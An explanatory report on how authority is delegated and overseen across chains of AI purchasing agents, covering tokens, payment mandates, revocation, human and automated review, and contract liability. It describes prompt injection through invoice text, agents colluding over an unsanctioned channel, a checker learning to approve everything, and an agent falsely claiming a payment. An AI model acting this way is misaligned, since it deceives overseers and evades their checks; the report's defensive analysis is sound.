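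With token exchange, a program can ask for a token with fewer permissions, and the server can insist on it, but neither is required. Jones and colleagues leave such policies to each company. OAuth's permissions are also fairly crude short labels, such as "create purchase orders", with no obvious place for a limit such as "brackets only, up to €2,500". NIST mentions two extensions that would help. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions, and Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to carry them along a chain of calls and narrow them on the way.

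Narrowing each credential doesn't limit the total. If the director allows €10,000 for a whole job and the purchasing agent gives three sourcing agents €5,000 each, every share is smaller than the original limit, but together they could spend €15,000. For n agents with limits L₁ to Lₙ, the company needs

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ L − S

where L is the limit for the job and S is what the company has already spent. Alternatively, one system can keep count as the orders arrive.

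*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes such a system, which reserves part of the budget before it issues a single-use credential, so two agents that each see €3,000 left couldn't both place a €2,400 order. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives an invented example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month on approved cloud services. The agent's credential for reviewing invoices doesn't let it pay them. To pay $3,800, it needs a separate one-time credential that is valid only for that payment. It could make six such payments in a month, but the system would refuse the seventh because it would exceed the monthly limit.

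The right limits are easy to set for a payment but hard for a search. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. If the limits are too tight, the sourcing agent keeps stopping to ask for more access, and people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

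### The confused deputy

Even when all credentials are correct, an agent with broad rights can misuse them by acting on a request from someone with narrower rights. Computer security experts call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy holds authority lent by its principal, and another party gets it to use that authority for the wrong purpose.

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent can read every supplier's contract, while a supplier's agent may ask only about its own invoices. The supplier's agent asks which bracket price the manufacturer considers normal. To answer, the invoice agent looks up a competitor's contract. The ERP allows the lookup because the invoice agent has permission to read that contract, and the invoice agent sends the price. Nobody has stolen a password or forged a token, but the supplier now has information it had no right to see.

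Conventional programs have the same problem, but they usually accept a fixed set of requests, so a developer can check each one in advance. An agent that accepts plain language can receive requests that no developer thought of.

The usual remedy is to require that both parties have the right to an action:

allowed actions = R(agent) ∩ R(requester)

If the supplier's agent logs in with its own token, the invoice agent can use token exchange to get a new token that still has the supplier as its subject. The ERP can then refuse any request made with that token for a competitor's contract. This requires the manufacturer to keep accounts for its suppliers' agents and to tie each request to the right account.

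It's harder to protect against instructions hidden in data. An invoice might contain an instruction to send future payments to a different bank account. A clerk would probably see this as a suspicious claim by the supplier, but an agent may treat it as an instruction from its own company. No requester logs in, so the system has no narrower set of rights to check the payment against, and the agent acts with its own valid token.

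Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent such attacks and how to limit the damage from those that succeed. Separating permissions, such as by keeping payment rights away from the agent that reads outside documents, mainly helps limit the damage.

### What a signature proves

A signed Agent Card mainly describes an agent rather than authorizing an action. The supplier's card describes the supplier's own agent and contains nothing about whether the manufacturer's agent may place this particular order.

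The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to set out how authority is passed down a chain of agents when they make payments. More than 60 firms supported it when Google introduced it in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement of the donation to 28 April 2026.

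AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. If the user won't be there to approve the final purchase, the process has five main steps:

1. The agent drafts *open* mandates with limits, such as acceptable items, quantities, sellers and a budget.
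2. The agent tells the user what it thinks it should buy. The user then approves the mandates on a trusted screen, which must run without a language model, and a signature records the approval.
3. The open mandates include a public key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.
4. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the seller signs the details. The agent signs *closed* mandates for exactly that offer.
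5. The seller and the payment companies check the signatures and limits with ordinary software.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In one of its samples, a mandate for a pair of gold sneakers is valid for one hour. A seller that is unsure it can meet the request can also require the user to come back and confirm.

| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What it doesn't show |
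|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Who published the description, and that nobody has changed it | That the agent has the listed skills, or that anyone authorised this purchase |
| Open mandate | That someone approved these limits for the agent with this key | That the limits include everything the user cares about |
| Closed mandate | That this agent accepted this exact offer | That the agent understood what the user needed |
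| Payment receipt | That the payment processor accepted or rejected the payment | That the goods arrived |

Suppose the director approves 1,000 brackets, part number B-20, at no more than €2.50 each from either of two suppliers. The agent orders painted brackets, although the drawing specifies zinc. All the signatures are valid and the order is within every limit, because no limit mentioned the coating. Signed proof of the user's intent, which AP2 presents as an answer to agents' errors, catches only errors that break a stated limit. The agent also drafts the limits, so if it misunderstood the request, the director has to notice the mistake on the screen.

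In one version of the process, the company that provides the agent signs the open mandate instead of the user, after the user consents. The seller then has that company's word that the user agreed.

A signature from the right person may not be enough for a business, because it remains mathematically valid even after that person leaves the company. *Provable Authority* would check each transaction against the company's current record of who may approve what. AP2 leaves this check to others. The same paper reports that Lan and colleagues extended AP2 so that software prevents a mandate from being used more than once. AP2 itself forbids an agent to present further mandates until a seller or payment company has rejected the previous attempt.

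AP2 doesn't yet fit the bracket order well. The current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the purchasing agent has no standard way to pass its mandate to the sourcing agent. The manufacturer also paid for its brackets by bank transfer, but according to the documentation, the first version was built for payments such as credit cards, with bank transfers planned for later.

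### Do two agents count as two people?

A dishonest clerk who can both add suppliers to the ERP and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it. Companies prevent this through separation of duties, which means no single person can do both.

An agent can cause the same loss without a dishonest motive. Suppose a forged email leads it to create a record for a bracket supplier with a criminal's bank account. When the invoice arrives, the agent checks it against that record, and the matching account numbers seem to confirm that the invoice is genuine. A second agent that checks the bank details against the signed contract might catch the mistake.

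Separate accounts are of little use if an agent can extend its own rights. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can give rights to agents it creates but never to itself. A company would also have to treat an agent and its helpers as one party, or the agent could create a helper to approve the agent's payments. One arrangement in *L3M* ties each approval to the exact contents of a file, so nobody can change the file after approval. *Provable Compliance* applies a similar rule to a payment file that needs two approvers. The system releases no money until both have approved the same fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered the account number.

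Two agents can have separate accounts and still run on one model under one administrator. Whether they count as separate depends on what goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Does a second agent help? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email misleads the agent that creates supplier records | Yes, if the second agent uses another source | A call to the supplier's known telephone number |
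| The model misreads a certain kind of invoice | Not much | A fixed rule, a person or perhaps a different model |
| An administrator changes both agents' instructions | No | A second administrator who must approve such changes |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. On one large test, two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but also for more accurate models, so the two best models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. The study compared different models. Two agents running on the same model would presumably make errors that are at least as similar, although different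 instructions and documents could make their errors differ somewhat.

Suppose two agents each miss 5% of fake suppliers. If their misses are independent, 0.25%, or one in 400, get past both. If the second agent misses 60% of the fakes the first one missed, 3% get past both, which is 12 times as many.

A more basic problem is that one administrator may control both agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues that separating powers is useful only if those powers can't be combined to get around the rules. In its design, agents propose actions, a rule-based engine decides whether to allow them, and another component issues the permissions. The design is secure only if these channels are independent, so anyone who controls all of them can defeat it. If one employee at the manufacturer can change both agents' instructions and grant their ERP rights, that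 employee can do everything the dishonest clerk could. An auditor should therefore not count the two agents as two people, even though they have separate accounts.

### Revocation when the task is three links away

The director changes her mind about the brackets at noon, after the purchasing agent has instructed the sourcing agent and the supplier's agent has accepted the order. If she revokes her own token, the tokens derived from it may still work. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. A company can choose to pass revocations on to derived tokens, but this isn't the default under the standard.

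Short token lifetimes limit how long agents can keep access after approval is revoked. Suppose every token lasts one hour and an agent can exchange it until its last minute. If an agent receives a token just before the director revokes her approval, it can exchange that token almost an hour later, and the next agent can do the same. The third token could then still work almost three hours after the revocation. If the server never lets a new token outlast the one it came from, the maximum falls to one hour. A static access key with no expiry could keep working until somebody deleted it.

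A short-lived token will expire before a sixteen-day order is finished, so the sourcing agent needs a new one to update the ERP when the supplier's dispatch notice arrives. The company can let the agent request one without the director, using a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, but this gives the company another credential to revoke. It is safer to check at each renewal whether the director's approval still stands.

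Revoking authority across companies is harder because each company has its own server. IETF's *AAP* (2026), a July draft unrelated to OAuth's token exchange standard, proposes that organisations pass revocations to one another within a fixed maximum time. This would help only if the supplier and its subcontractors also adopted the system.

Even immediate revocation doesn't undo what agents have already done. It can stop the sourcing agent from placing another order, but the manufacturer still has to ask the supplier to cancel the first one, and the supplier then has to cancel the plating job. Whether the manufacturer still has to pay is a legal question.

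### Research proposals and NIST's project

Researchers disagree more about how much delegated authority should include than about whether it is needed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* stays close to existing practice and compares an agent's permission to the permission people give a calendar app. Agents act more freely than a calendar app does, so the limits need more care. This is the easiest proposal to adopt, because companies already have much of the software.

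*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) proposes infrastructure outside the agents that would have three functions: tracing actions to the people or companies responsible, shaping how agents deal with one another, and detecting and remedying harm. Tokens and mandates mostly serve the first two. In the bracket order, the third would include stopping the plating job and getting the money back, but the protocols offer little for this beyond requests and records.

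In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that delegation also involves responsibility, accountability, clear roles, clear intent and ways to establish trust, and that it should adapt when circumstances change. The order for painted brackets lacked clear intent, which no credential could have supplied. *AESP* (2026) turns part of this framework into software, with eight fixed policy checks, a queue for human review and commitments that both sides sign. These mechanisms can enforce a price limit, but they would have allowed that order unless somebody had written a rule about coatings.

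NIST is working on the narrower question of how existing identity standards apply to agents. Its concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has since published a summary of the comments and accepts feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of the concept paper's "AI".

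NIST plans to produce a practical guide with working examples, but the page describes the concept paper as an outline for a potential project and lists no finished guide. Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. That would cover the hand-off from the purchasing agent to the sourcing agent. They leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first effort would not cover a supplier that receives an order from an unknown company's agent.

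## Can people oversee work that agents hand to one another?

The order for painted brackets went through with valid credentials. A buyer who knew the drawing could have stopped it, but only if they saw the order before the supplier began painting.

A company can have people check agents' work at three points. A person can approve each consequential action before it happens (a "human in the loop") or watch the agents and step in when something looks wrong (a "human on the loop"). An auditor can also examine finished cases later.

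| | Approval of each action | Supervision with power to stop | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person looks | Before the order goes out | While the supplier is working on it | Weeks or months later |
| What it can prevent | This wrong order | Further harm, if the supplier can still cancel | More wrong orders of the same kind |
| What it tends to miss | Mistakes that show only across several orders | Mistakes that raise no alarm | Cases outside the sample |
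| Main cost | A wait and some work for every action | Somebody on duty whenever the agents run | Losses until the auditor finds the problem |

Human approval suits steps that are hard to reverse, such as a prepayment. But an agent that needs approval at three in the morning may have to wait until nine, and the company then loses much of the speed it wanted from the agent. Supervision avoids the wait, but pressing a stop button, like revoking a token, doesn't stop work the agent has already passed to the supplier.

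An audit has to cover the steps as well as the result. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of retail tasks by the original measure, but on only 58% when success also required correct procedure. An auditor who checked only that the brackets arrived and the amounts matched would pass work that reached the right result through an incorrect procedure.

### Reviewing 10,000 cases a day

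Suppose a large company's agents settle 10,000 invoices a day and get 3% of them wrong. If a person takes five minutes to review an invoice, reviewing them all would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time employees. The company therefore uses software to flag suspicious invoices. The software catches 80% of the wrong invoices and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
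|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person | 240 | 194 | 434 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,506 | 9,566 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 434 reviews take about 36 hours, enough work for four or five people. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, 60 wrong invoices still go through.

In general, let N be the number of cases and e the share that are wrong. The flag marks a share r of the wrong cases and a share f of the correct ones, and reviewers recognise a share h of the wrong cases they see. Then

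reviews = N × [e × r + (1 − e) × f]

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − r × h)

If the reviewers recognise only three quarters of the wrong invoices they check, the number of wrong invoices that get through doubles from 60 to 120. The company could make the flag more sensitive, but if flagging 95% of the wrong invoices meant also flagging 10% of the correct ones, the reviewers would have 1,255 invoices to check a day, which would take 105 hours.

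Better agents reduce this work less than one might expect. If the error rate fell from 3% to 0.3%, the reviewers would still get about 223 cases a day, because most would be false alarms. Only one flagged invoice in nine would be wrong, compared with more than half before, so the reviewers would have less reason to expect an error in any given invoice.

The company also has to find out that the 60 unflagged errors exist. Auditing random unflagged invoices is a reasonable way to test the flag, though an inefficient way to correct invoices. If auditors check 200 a day, they will spend about 17 hours to find one or two errors. After 20 working days, they will have found about 25 errors in 4,000 invoices, enough to estimate that the flag misses between 35 and 85 errors each day.

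### How well people watch machines

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate industrial processes because they consider people unreliable, then expect the same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People find it hard to stay attentive when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they no longer practise. A company that uses agents for purchasing might ask a buyer who hasn't negotiated for two years to rescue a negotiation that has already gone wrong.

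Later researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with an automated aid missed events that the aid didn't report, and followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). An invoice reviewer could make the same mistakes by trusting an invoice because no agent flagged it, or by accepting an agent's wrong correction.

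The most detailed recent figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Most of those commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

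A company that adds a tired approver to a decent automated check may gain almost nothing. An automated check that uses a model to classify each command blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a buyer spending the company's money. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of constant approval requests, but notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

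Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of the ones the agent presented. Some may have preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Still, it suggests that a buyer might give more thought to one page describing the whole bracket purchase than to fifteen requests to approve its separate steps.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the programming agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to active monitoring.

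That interpretation is plausible, but more interruptions don't prove that people interrupt at the right moments. In a sample of interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Across Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A buyer who interrupts an agent after it has sent an order also has fewer options than a programmer, who can undo most changes to their code.

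### Violations that no single agent can see

When one agent handles the whole purchase, its supervisor can at least read one log from start to finish. When several agents share the work, the facts are spread over several logs, and the supervisor can't read the ones other companies keep. Agents can also complete several hand-offs before a buyer can open the first alert.

Even a buyer who read every message would miss some mistakes. Suppose the pump manufacturer is bidding for a contract that must remain secret until both sides sign, and it has given this rule only to the sales department's agent. The production planning agent requests 1,000 extra brackets and names the customer they are for. The purchasing agent passes the customer's name to three suppliers to explain the urgency, and one of them also supplies a competitor.

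Each agent did something it was allowed to do. The planning agent may share customer names within the company, and the purchasing agent may explain its orders to suppliers. A buyer who had to approve the email would have caught the problem only if they knew about the secrecy rule.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) use the term "context-fragmented violation" for cases where every action complies with the rules the acting agent knows, but the actions together break a rule of the organisation. Both researchers work at Atlassian, which sells workplace software. They wrote 200 workflows for 17 agents in seven departments. A violation occurred in 160 of the workflows, and the other 40 were legitimate. They gave each agent only the policies it would realistically know in its department.

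Wu and Gong tested eight models, and all of them carried out some of the violations. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13.8% of the risky cases, GPT-5.4 in 83.8% and GPT-5.4-mini in 97.5%. Wu and Gong attribute much of the difference to how each developer trained its models for safety. They also note that a cautious model may complete fewer tasks.

However, many of the cases don't quite fit the definition. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge single actions without any information from other departments. It caught 74% of the violations and blocked none of the legitimate cases, so most of the violations were recognisable without that information. It caught none of the 20 cases in which an agent could infer a secret from harmless-looking data. Those cases are better evidence that some violations are invisible from inside one department.

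GPT-5.4 carried out most of the violations when its job was to finish the task but recognised most of them when its job was to judge. The instructions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a second agent can be a useful check even if it runs on the same model.

Wu and Gong propose a system called Distributed Sentinel, which places a small program beside each agent. When information leaves the sales department, that department's program attaches a signed tag that identifies its source and any restrictions. The tag stays with later summaries, so an agent that rewrites "the secret Norwegian contract" as "an urgent export order" doesn't remove the restriction. Before the purchasing agent emails a supplier, its program queries the sales department's program to check whether this information may leave the company. The reply is only yes or no, so the purchasing department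 doesn't learn the secret.

With this system, the violation rates of the eight models fell to between 3.1% and 6.2%. But judging by the accuracy figures, it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate cases. The researchers had made these cases resemble violations, so the system should block a smaller share of legitimate work in ordinary use. Participants in their user study estimated that it would block less than 2% of legitimate operations, but this was only their opinion.

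The system can only enforce rules that some department has recorded. If the sales director promised secrecy and told no one else, every program in the chain would allow the email. Wu and Gong also assume that nobody has taken control of the agents, so they leave deliberate attacks to other defences.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents into three broad kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but fail to act together. Conflict arises from incompatible goals, and collusion is cooperation that the people affected don't want.

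Miscoordination is probably the easiest problem for the pump manufacturer to detect. If two agents each order the 100 missing brackets, the ERP shows two orders for the same shortage, and ordinary software can compare them.

A conflict between agents can look like normal activity in each agent's own log. For example, one agent may increase the stock of brackets to avoid production delays while another cancels orders to save cash. Each agent meets its own target, but the company pays cancellation fees and still runs short of brackets. A supervisor would have to look at both agents' changes over several weeks and decide which target matters more, because approving actions one at a time doesn't settle that question.

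Collusion is a particular problem when the company relies on one agent to check another. If the company judges both agents by how quickly orders go out, the checker may learn to approve whatever the purchasing agent sends. METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test had coordinated over an unsanctioned channel. A supervisor who reads only the official messages between agents could miss this, so the company also needs to restrict where agents can write and check what they changed in its systems.

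### A frame for the bracket purchase

Calvanese and colleagues propose framed autonomy, in which people set limits in advance so they don't have to judge every step. The normative part of a frame sets out what agents must, may and must not do, while the operational part describes steps for reaching the goal. An operational instruction might tell an agent to email production planning, update the delivery date and then accept a partial delivery. A normative rule could forbid the agent from accepting a partial delivery without telling production planning, and leave the rest to the agent.

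The bracket purchase might have a frame like this:

| Rule | What enforces it | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 zinc-coated brackets by 22 May, at no more than €2.50 each | Software compares the order with the drawing, date and price limit | When to order and how to negotiate |
| Use only approved suppliers | The ERP rejects orders to others | Which approved supplier to use |
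| Tell production planning before accepting fewer brackets or a later date | Software holds the change until planning confirms | Whether to propose the change |
| Pay only after the goods receipt | The ERP blocks earlier payments | How to resolve an incorrect invoice |
| Get two people's approval for new bank details | The ERP requires both approvals | Nothing |

An order for painted brackets would now fail the first check because somebody has added the coating to the frame. The next mistake may involve something the frame doesn't cover, such as packaging. A person who reads the order might notice the wrong packaging without a rule, so the frame reduces the need for human judgement but doesn't remove it. Calvanese and colleagues also treat writing frames as an unsolved problem. They suggest that a language model could draft rules from written policies, or that software could infer them from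 the records of well-behaved agents.

Calvanese and colleagues list another open problem, which is how to make agents use the frame when they make decisions. Luna, for example, lost track of its own attendance policy. For payments and approvals, a company doesn't have to wait for a solution, because the ERP system can enforce the rules.

The secrecy rule is harder to include. If the company gives the purchasing agent a list of secret contracts, the agent can avoid naming them to suppliers, but a supplier that manipulates the agent may obtain the list. Calvanese and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the context it needs to limit the damage from such an attack, but this also makes context-fragmented violations more likely. Distributed Sentinel's yes-or-no answers are one compromise, but they require every department to maintain another system.

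### Does an explanation show why the agent acted?

Calvanese and colleagues also want agents to explain their decisions, so that people can trust them, find biases, assign responsibility and demonstrate compliance. The explanations should give the actual causes of an action. The manifesto lists this as an open problem, partly because one action may follow another without being caused by it.

A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, so a convincing explanation can be wrong. In the Salesforce benchmark, an agent falsely claimed to have made up a payment. An auditor who believed it would have been wrong about both what happened and why.

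The pump manufacturer can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact it cited and repeating the decision. Suppose an agent chooses supplier A over supplier B because, it says, A delivers three days sooner. In a test copy of the ERP, the company swaps the two delivery times and changes nothing else. If the agent now chooses B, delivery time probably mattered. If it still chooses A, the company can swap the order in which the suppliers appear to test whether order mattered, since the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* strongly favoured the first proposal they received.

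The test needs more than one repetition because the same agent can make different choices in identical cases. If it chooses A in 18 of 20 runs with the original delivery times and in 17 of 20 with the times swapped, delivery time made little difference, whatever reason the agent gave. Testing every order this way would take too much work, but it would be worth doing for a disputed order or a small sample.

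Explanations are still useful when they contain facts that someone can check. If an agent explains that production planning agreed to a part delivery at 02:50, an auditor can look for the message recording that agreement. Finding it would confirm the agreement, but not that the agent had read the message before accepting the delivery.

Anthropic's automated check on its programming agent is given the user's requests and the actions the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's own messages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company left those messages out because the agent might use them to persuade the check to approve a dangerous action. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tools, the check performed worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

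### Agents that check other agents

An agent can check all 10,000 invoices a day, which no affordable team of people could do. It also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked dangerous commands at about the same rate no matter how long the session had lasted.

Such a check can miss unauthorised work when one agent hands a task to another, because the managing agent's instruction replaces the user's request and makes the task appear authorised. The purchasing agent might tell the sourcing agent to order 5,000 brackets when the director asked for 1,000, and a check that saw only the sourcing agent's instructions would find nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore checks the work when one agent hands it over, while the original request is still visible, and again when the results come back.

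Anthropic's check still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand that the check missed 81% of such actions in a stress test.

A checker's overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the worker's actual errors. The share of all cases that are wrong and still get through is

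Pr(wrong and accepted) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(accepted | wrong)

If 3% of 10,000 daily invoices are wrong and the checker accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 120 wrong invoices get through each day. If it also accepts every correct invoice, it is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 97% for a checker that accepts everything.

The main objection to using agents as checkers is that models tend to make the same errors, which also weakens the separation of duties between agents. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, models acting as judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. This could easily happen in purchasing, where a company might save money by running the purchasing agent on a cheap model and the checker on a better one from the same developer.

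Adding more judges helps less than the number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of models which of two answers was better and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Their main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.206, which gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. The panels below judged the same 400 pairs of answers, so the figure for the panel of ten differs slightly.

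| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | n_eff | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average single judge. A company that uses three such models as checkers should therefore not treat a unanimous verdict as three separate confirmations.

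The judges' accuracy matters as well as their independence. The mixed panel had much more independent evidence than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate because it included weaker judges. On a second dataset, where even the leading models were often wrong, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with known answers to choose the voting method. They studied judgements about written answers, so the correlations could be higher or lower for invoices.

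Using a different type of judge may not prevent correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models designed to make decisions and found that their errors were correlated too. The study covered only two decision models and couldn't determine the cause.

A fixed rule avoids some of these shared errors because it doesn't interpret anything. Software can compare the invoice amount with the order amount, but it can't decide whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is reasonable. Somebody has to decide which checks software can do and which need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) warns against leaving this decision to a language model, because models agree in obvious cases but tend to make the same mistakes in difficult ones. Its evidence on agents includes 73 rules from a single credit agent, only 24 of which required judgement,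 so the error rates are uncertain. A company can still follow the advice with little effort by having someone who knows the process sort the rules before the agents start.

To find out how much a second check adds, the company can plant errors. Suppose it puts 200 altered invoices into a test queue, and the checking agent and a human reviewer each miss 40. If their misses were independent, about eight invoices would get past both. If 30 get past both, the second check is catching only ten of the 40 that the first one missed, and the company would do better to give the reviewer different information than to add a third check of the same kind. The planted errors should also include cases like the email about the secret contract, where each message looks harmless and spotting the problem requires knowing a rule from another department.

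## Who is legally responsible for what a chain of agents does?

Some errors get past every check, and somebody has to pay for them. Suppose the pump manufacturer, a company in the EU, orders another 1,000 brackets. The supplier's price list gives €24 for a box of ten, but the supplier's agent quotes €24 per bracket. Nobody has set a price limit for this purchase, and the manufacturer's agent accepts the quote. The order comes to €24,000 instead of €2,400.

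A sole trader with a small workshop would have made the same brackets for €2,200. The manufacturer's agent never asked her for a quote, because it drops every supplier with a low credit score. Her score came from a third company's agent, which had counted another person's unpaid debt against her.

Contract law covers the wrong price, because the manufacturer and the supplier dealt with each other. The trader has no contract with anyone involved, so she has to rely on laws that protect people from automated decisions.

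### Can two agents make a contract?

A contract normally arises when two parties express their will to each other, usually through an offer and an acceptance. Here, nobody at either company knew the price when the agents agreed on it, so the manufacturer might argue that it never agreed to anything.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) wrote a Model Law on Automated Contracting to settle arguments over automated contracts, and published it with a guide for lawmakers. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that led to it. Article 7 links each action to a person or company. If the parties to the contract have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever uses the system to take it, even if they didn't expect the result.

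The user isn't always obvious, since the manufacturer may rent its agent from a vendor that runs it on the vendor's computers. The guide suggests looking at factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. These three all point to the manufacturer, which chose to let the agent buy parts, could have set a price limit and wanted the brackets.

The word "agent" can be misleading here. In law, an agent is usually a person or company with authority to act for someone else. UNCITRAL's guide instead treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so the manufacturer can't blame its software as it might blame an employee who ignored instructions.

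The Model Law binds nobody until a country copies it into its own law. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and that December the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), more than 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce. In countries that haven't enacted the Model Law, courts have to apply their ordinary contract law to the bracket order.

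### Who pays for the wrong price?

Even if the acceptance is linked to the manufacturer, the manufacturer may not have to pay the €24,000. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a company bears the risk of what its automated system does. Article 8 of the Model Law, an article that is optional for countries, makes an exception. Under that exception, the supplier can't rely on the acceptance if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer didn't expect it.

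The result depends heavily on how wrong the price is. If the usual price is €2.40, a court that applied Article 8 would probably decide like this:

| Price the agents agreed | Who loses by it | Likely result under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| €2.60 | The manufacturer, by €200 | The manufacturer pays, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| €24.00 | The manufacturer, by €21,600 | The supplier can't insist on the price, because no buyer would expect to pay ten times the usual amount |
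| €0.24 | The supplier, by €2,160 | The manufacturer can't insist on the price, for the same reason |

It is hard to determine what the supplier "knew" when only its agent saw the acceptance. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this, and one suggestion was that a company's state of mind could be inferred from how it designed its system and the circumstances in which it deployed it. UNCITRAL left the rule out, so judges have to decide. The manufacturer's position would be stronger if its agent had sent a signed mandate with a limit of €2.50 per bracket, because the supplier could then hardly claim that €24 looked normal.

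In countries without Article 8, the manufacturer would have to use the ordinary rules on mistake, which vary between legal systems. It might also have a claim if the supplier's agent had made a false statement, for example that €24 was the usual market price.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, deals with false statements by software. Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to another page of the airline's website, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the refund.

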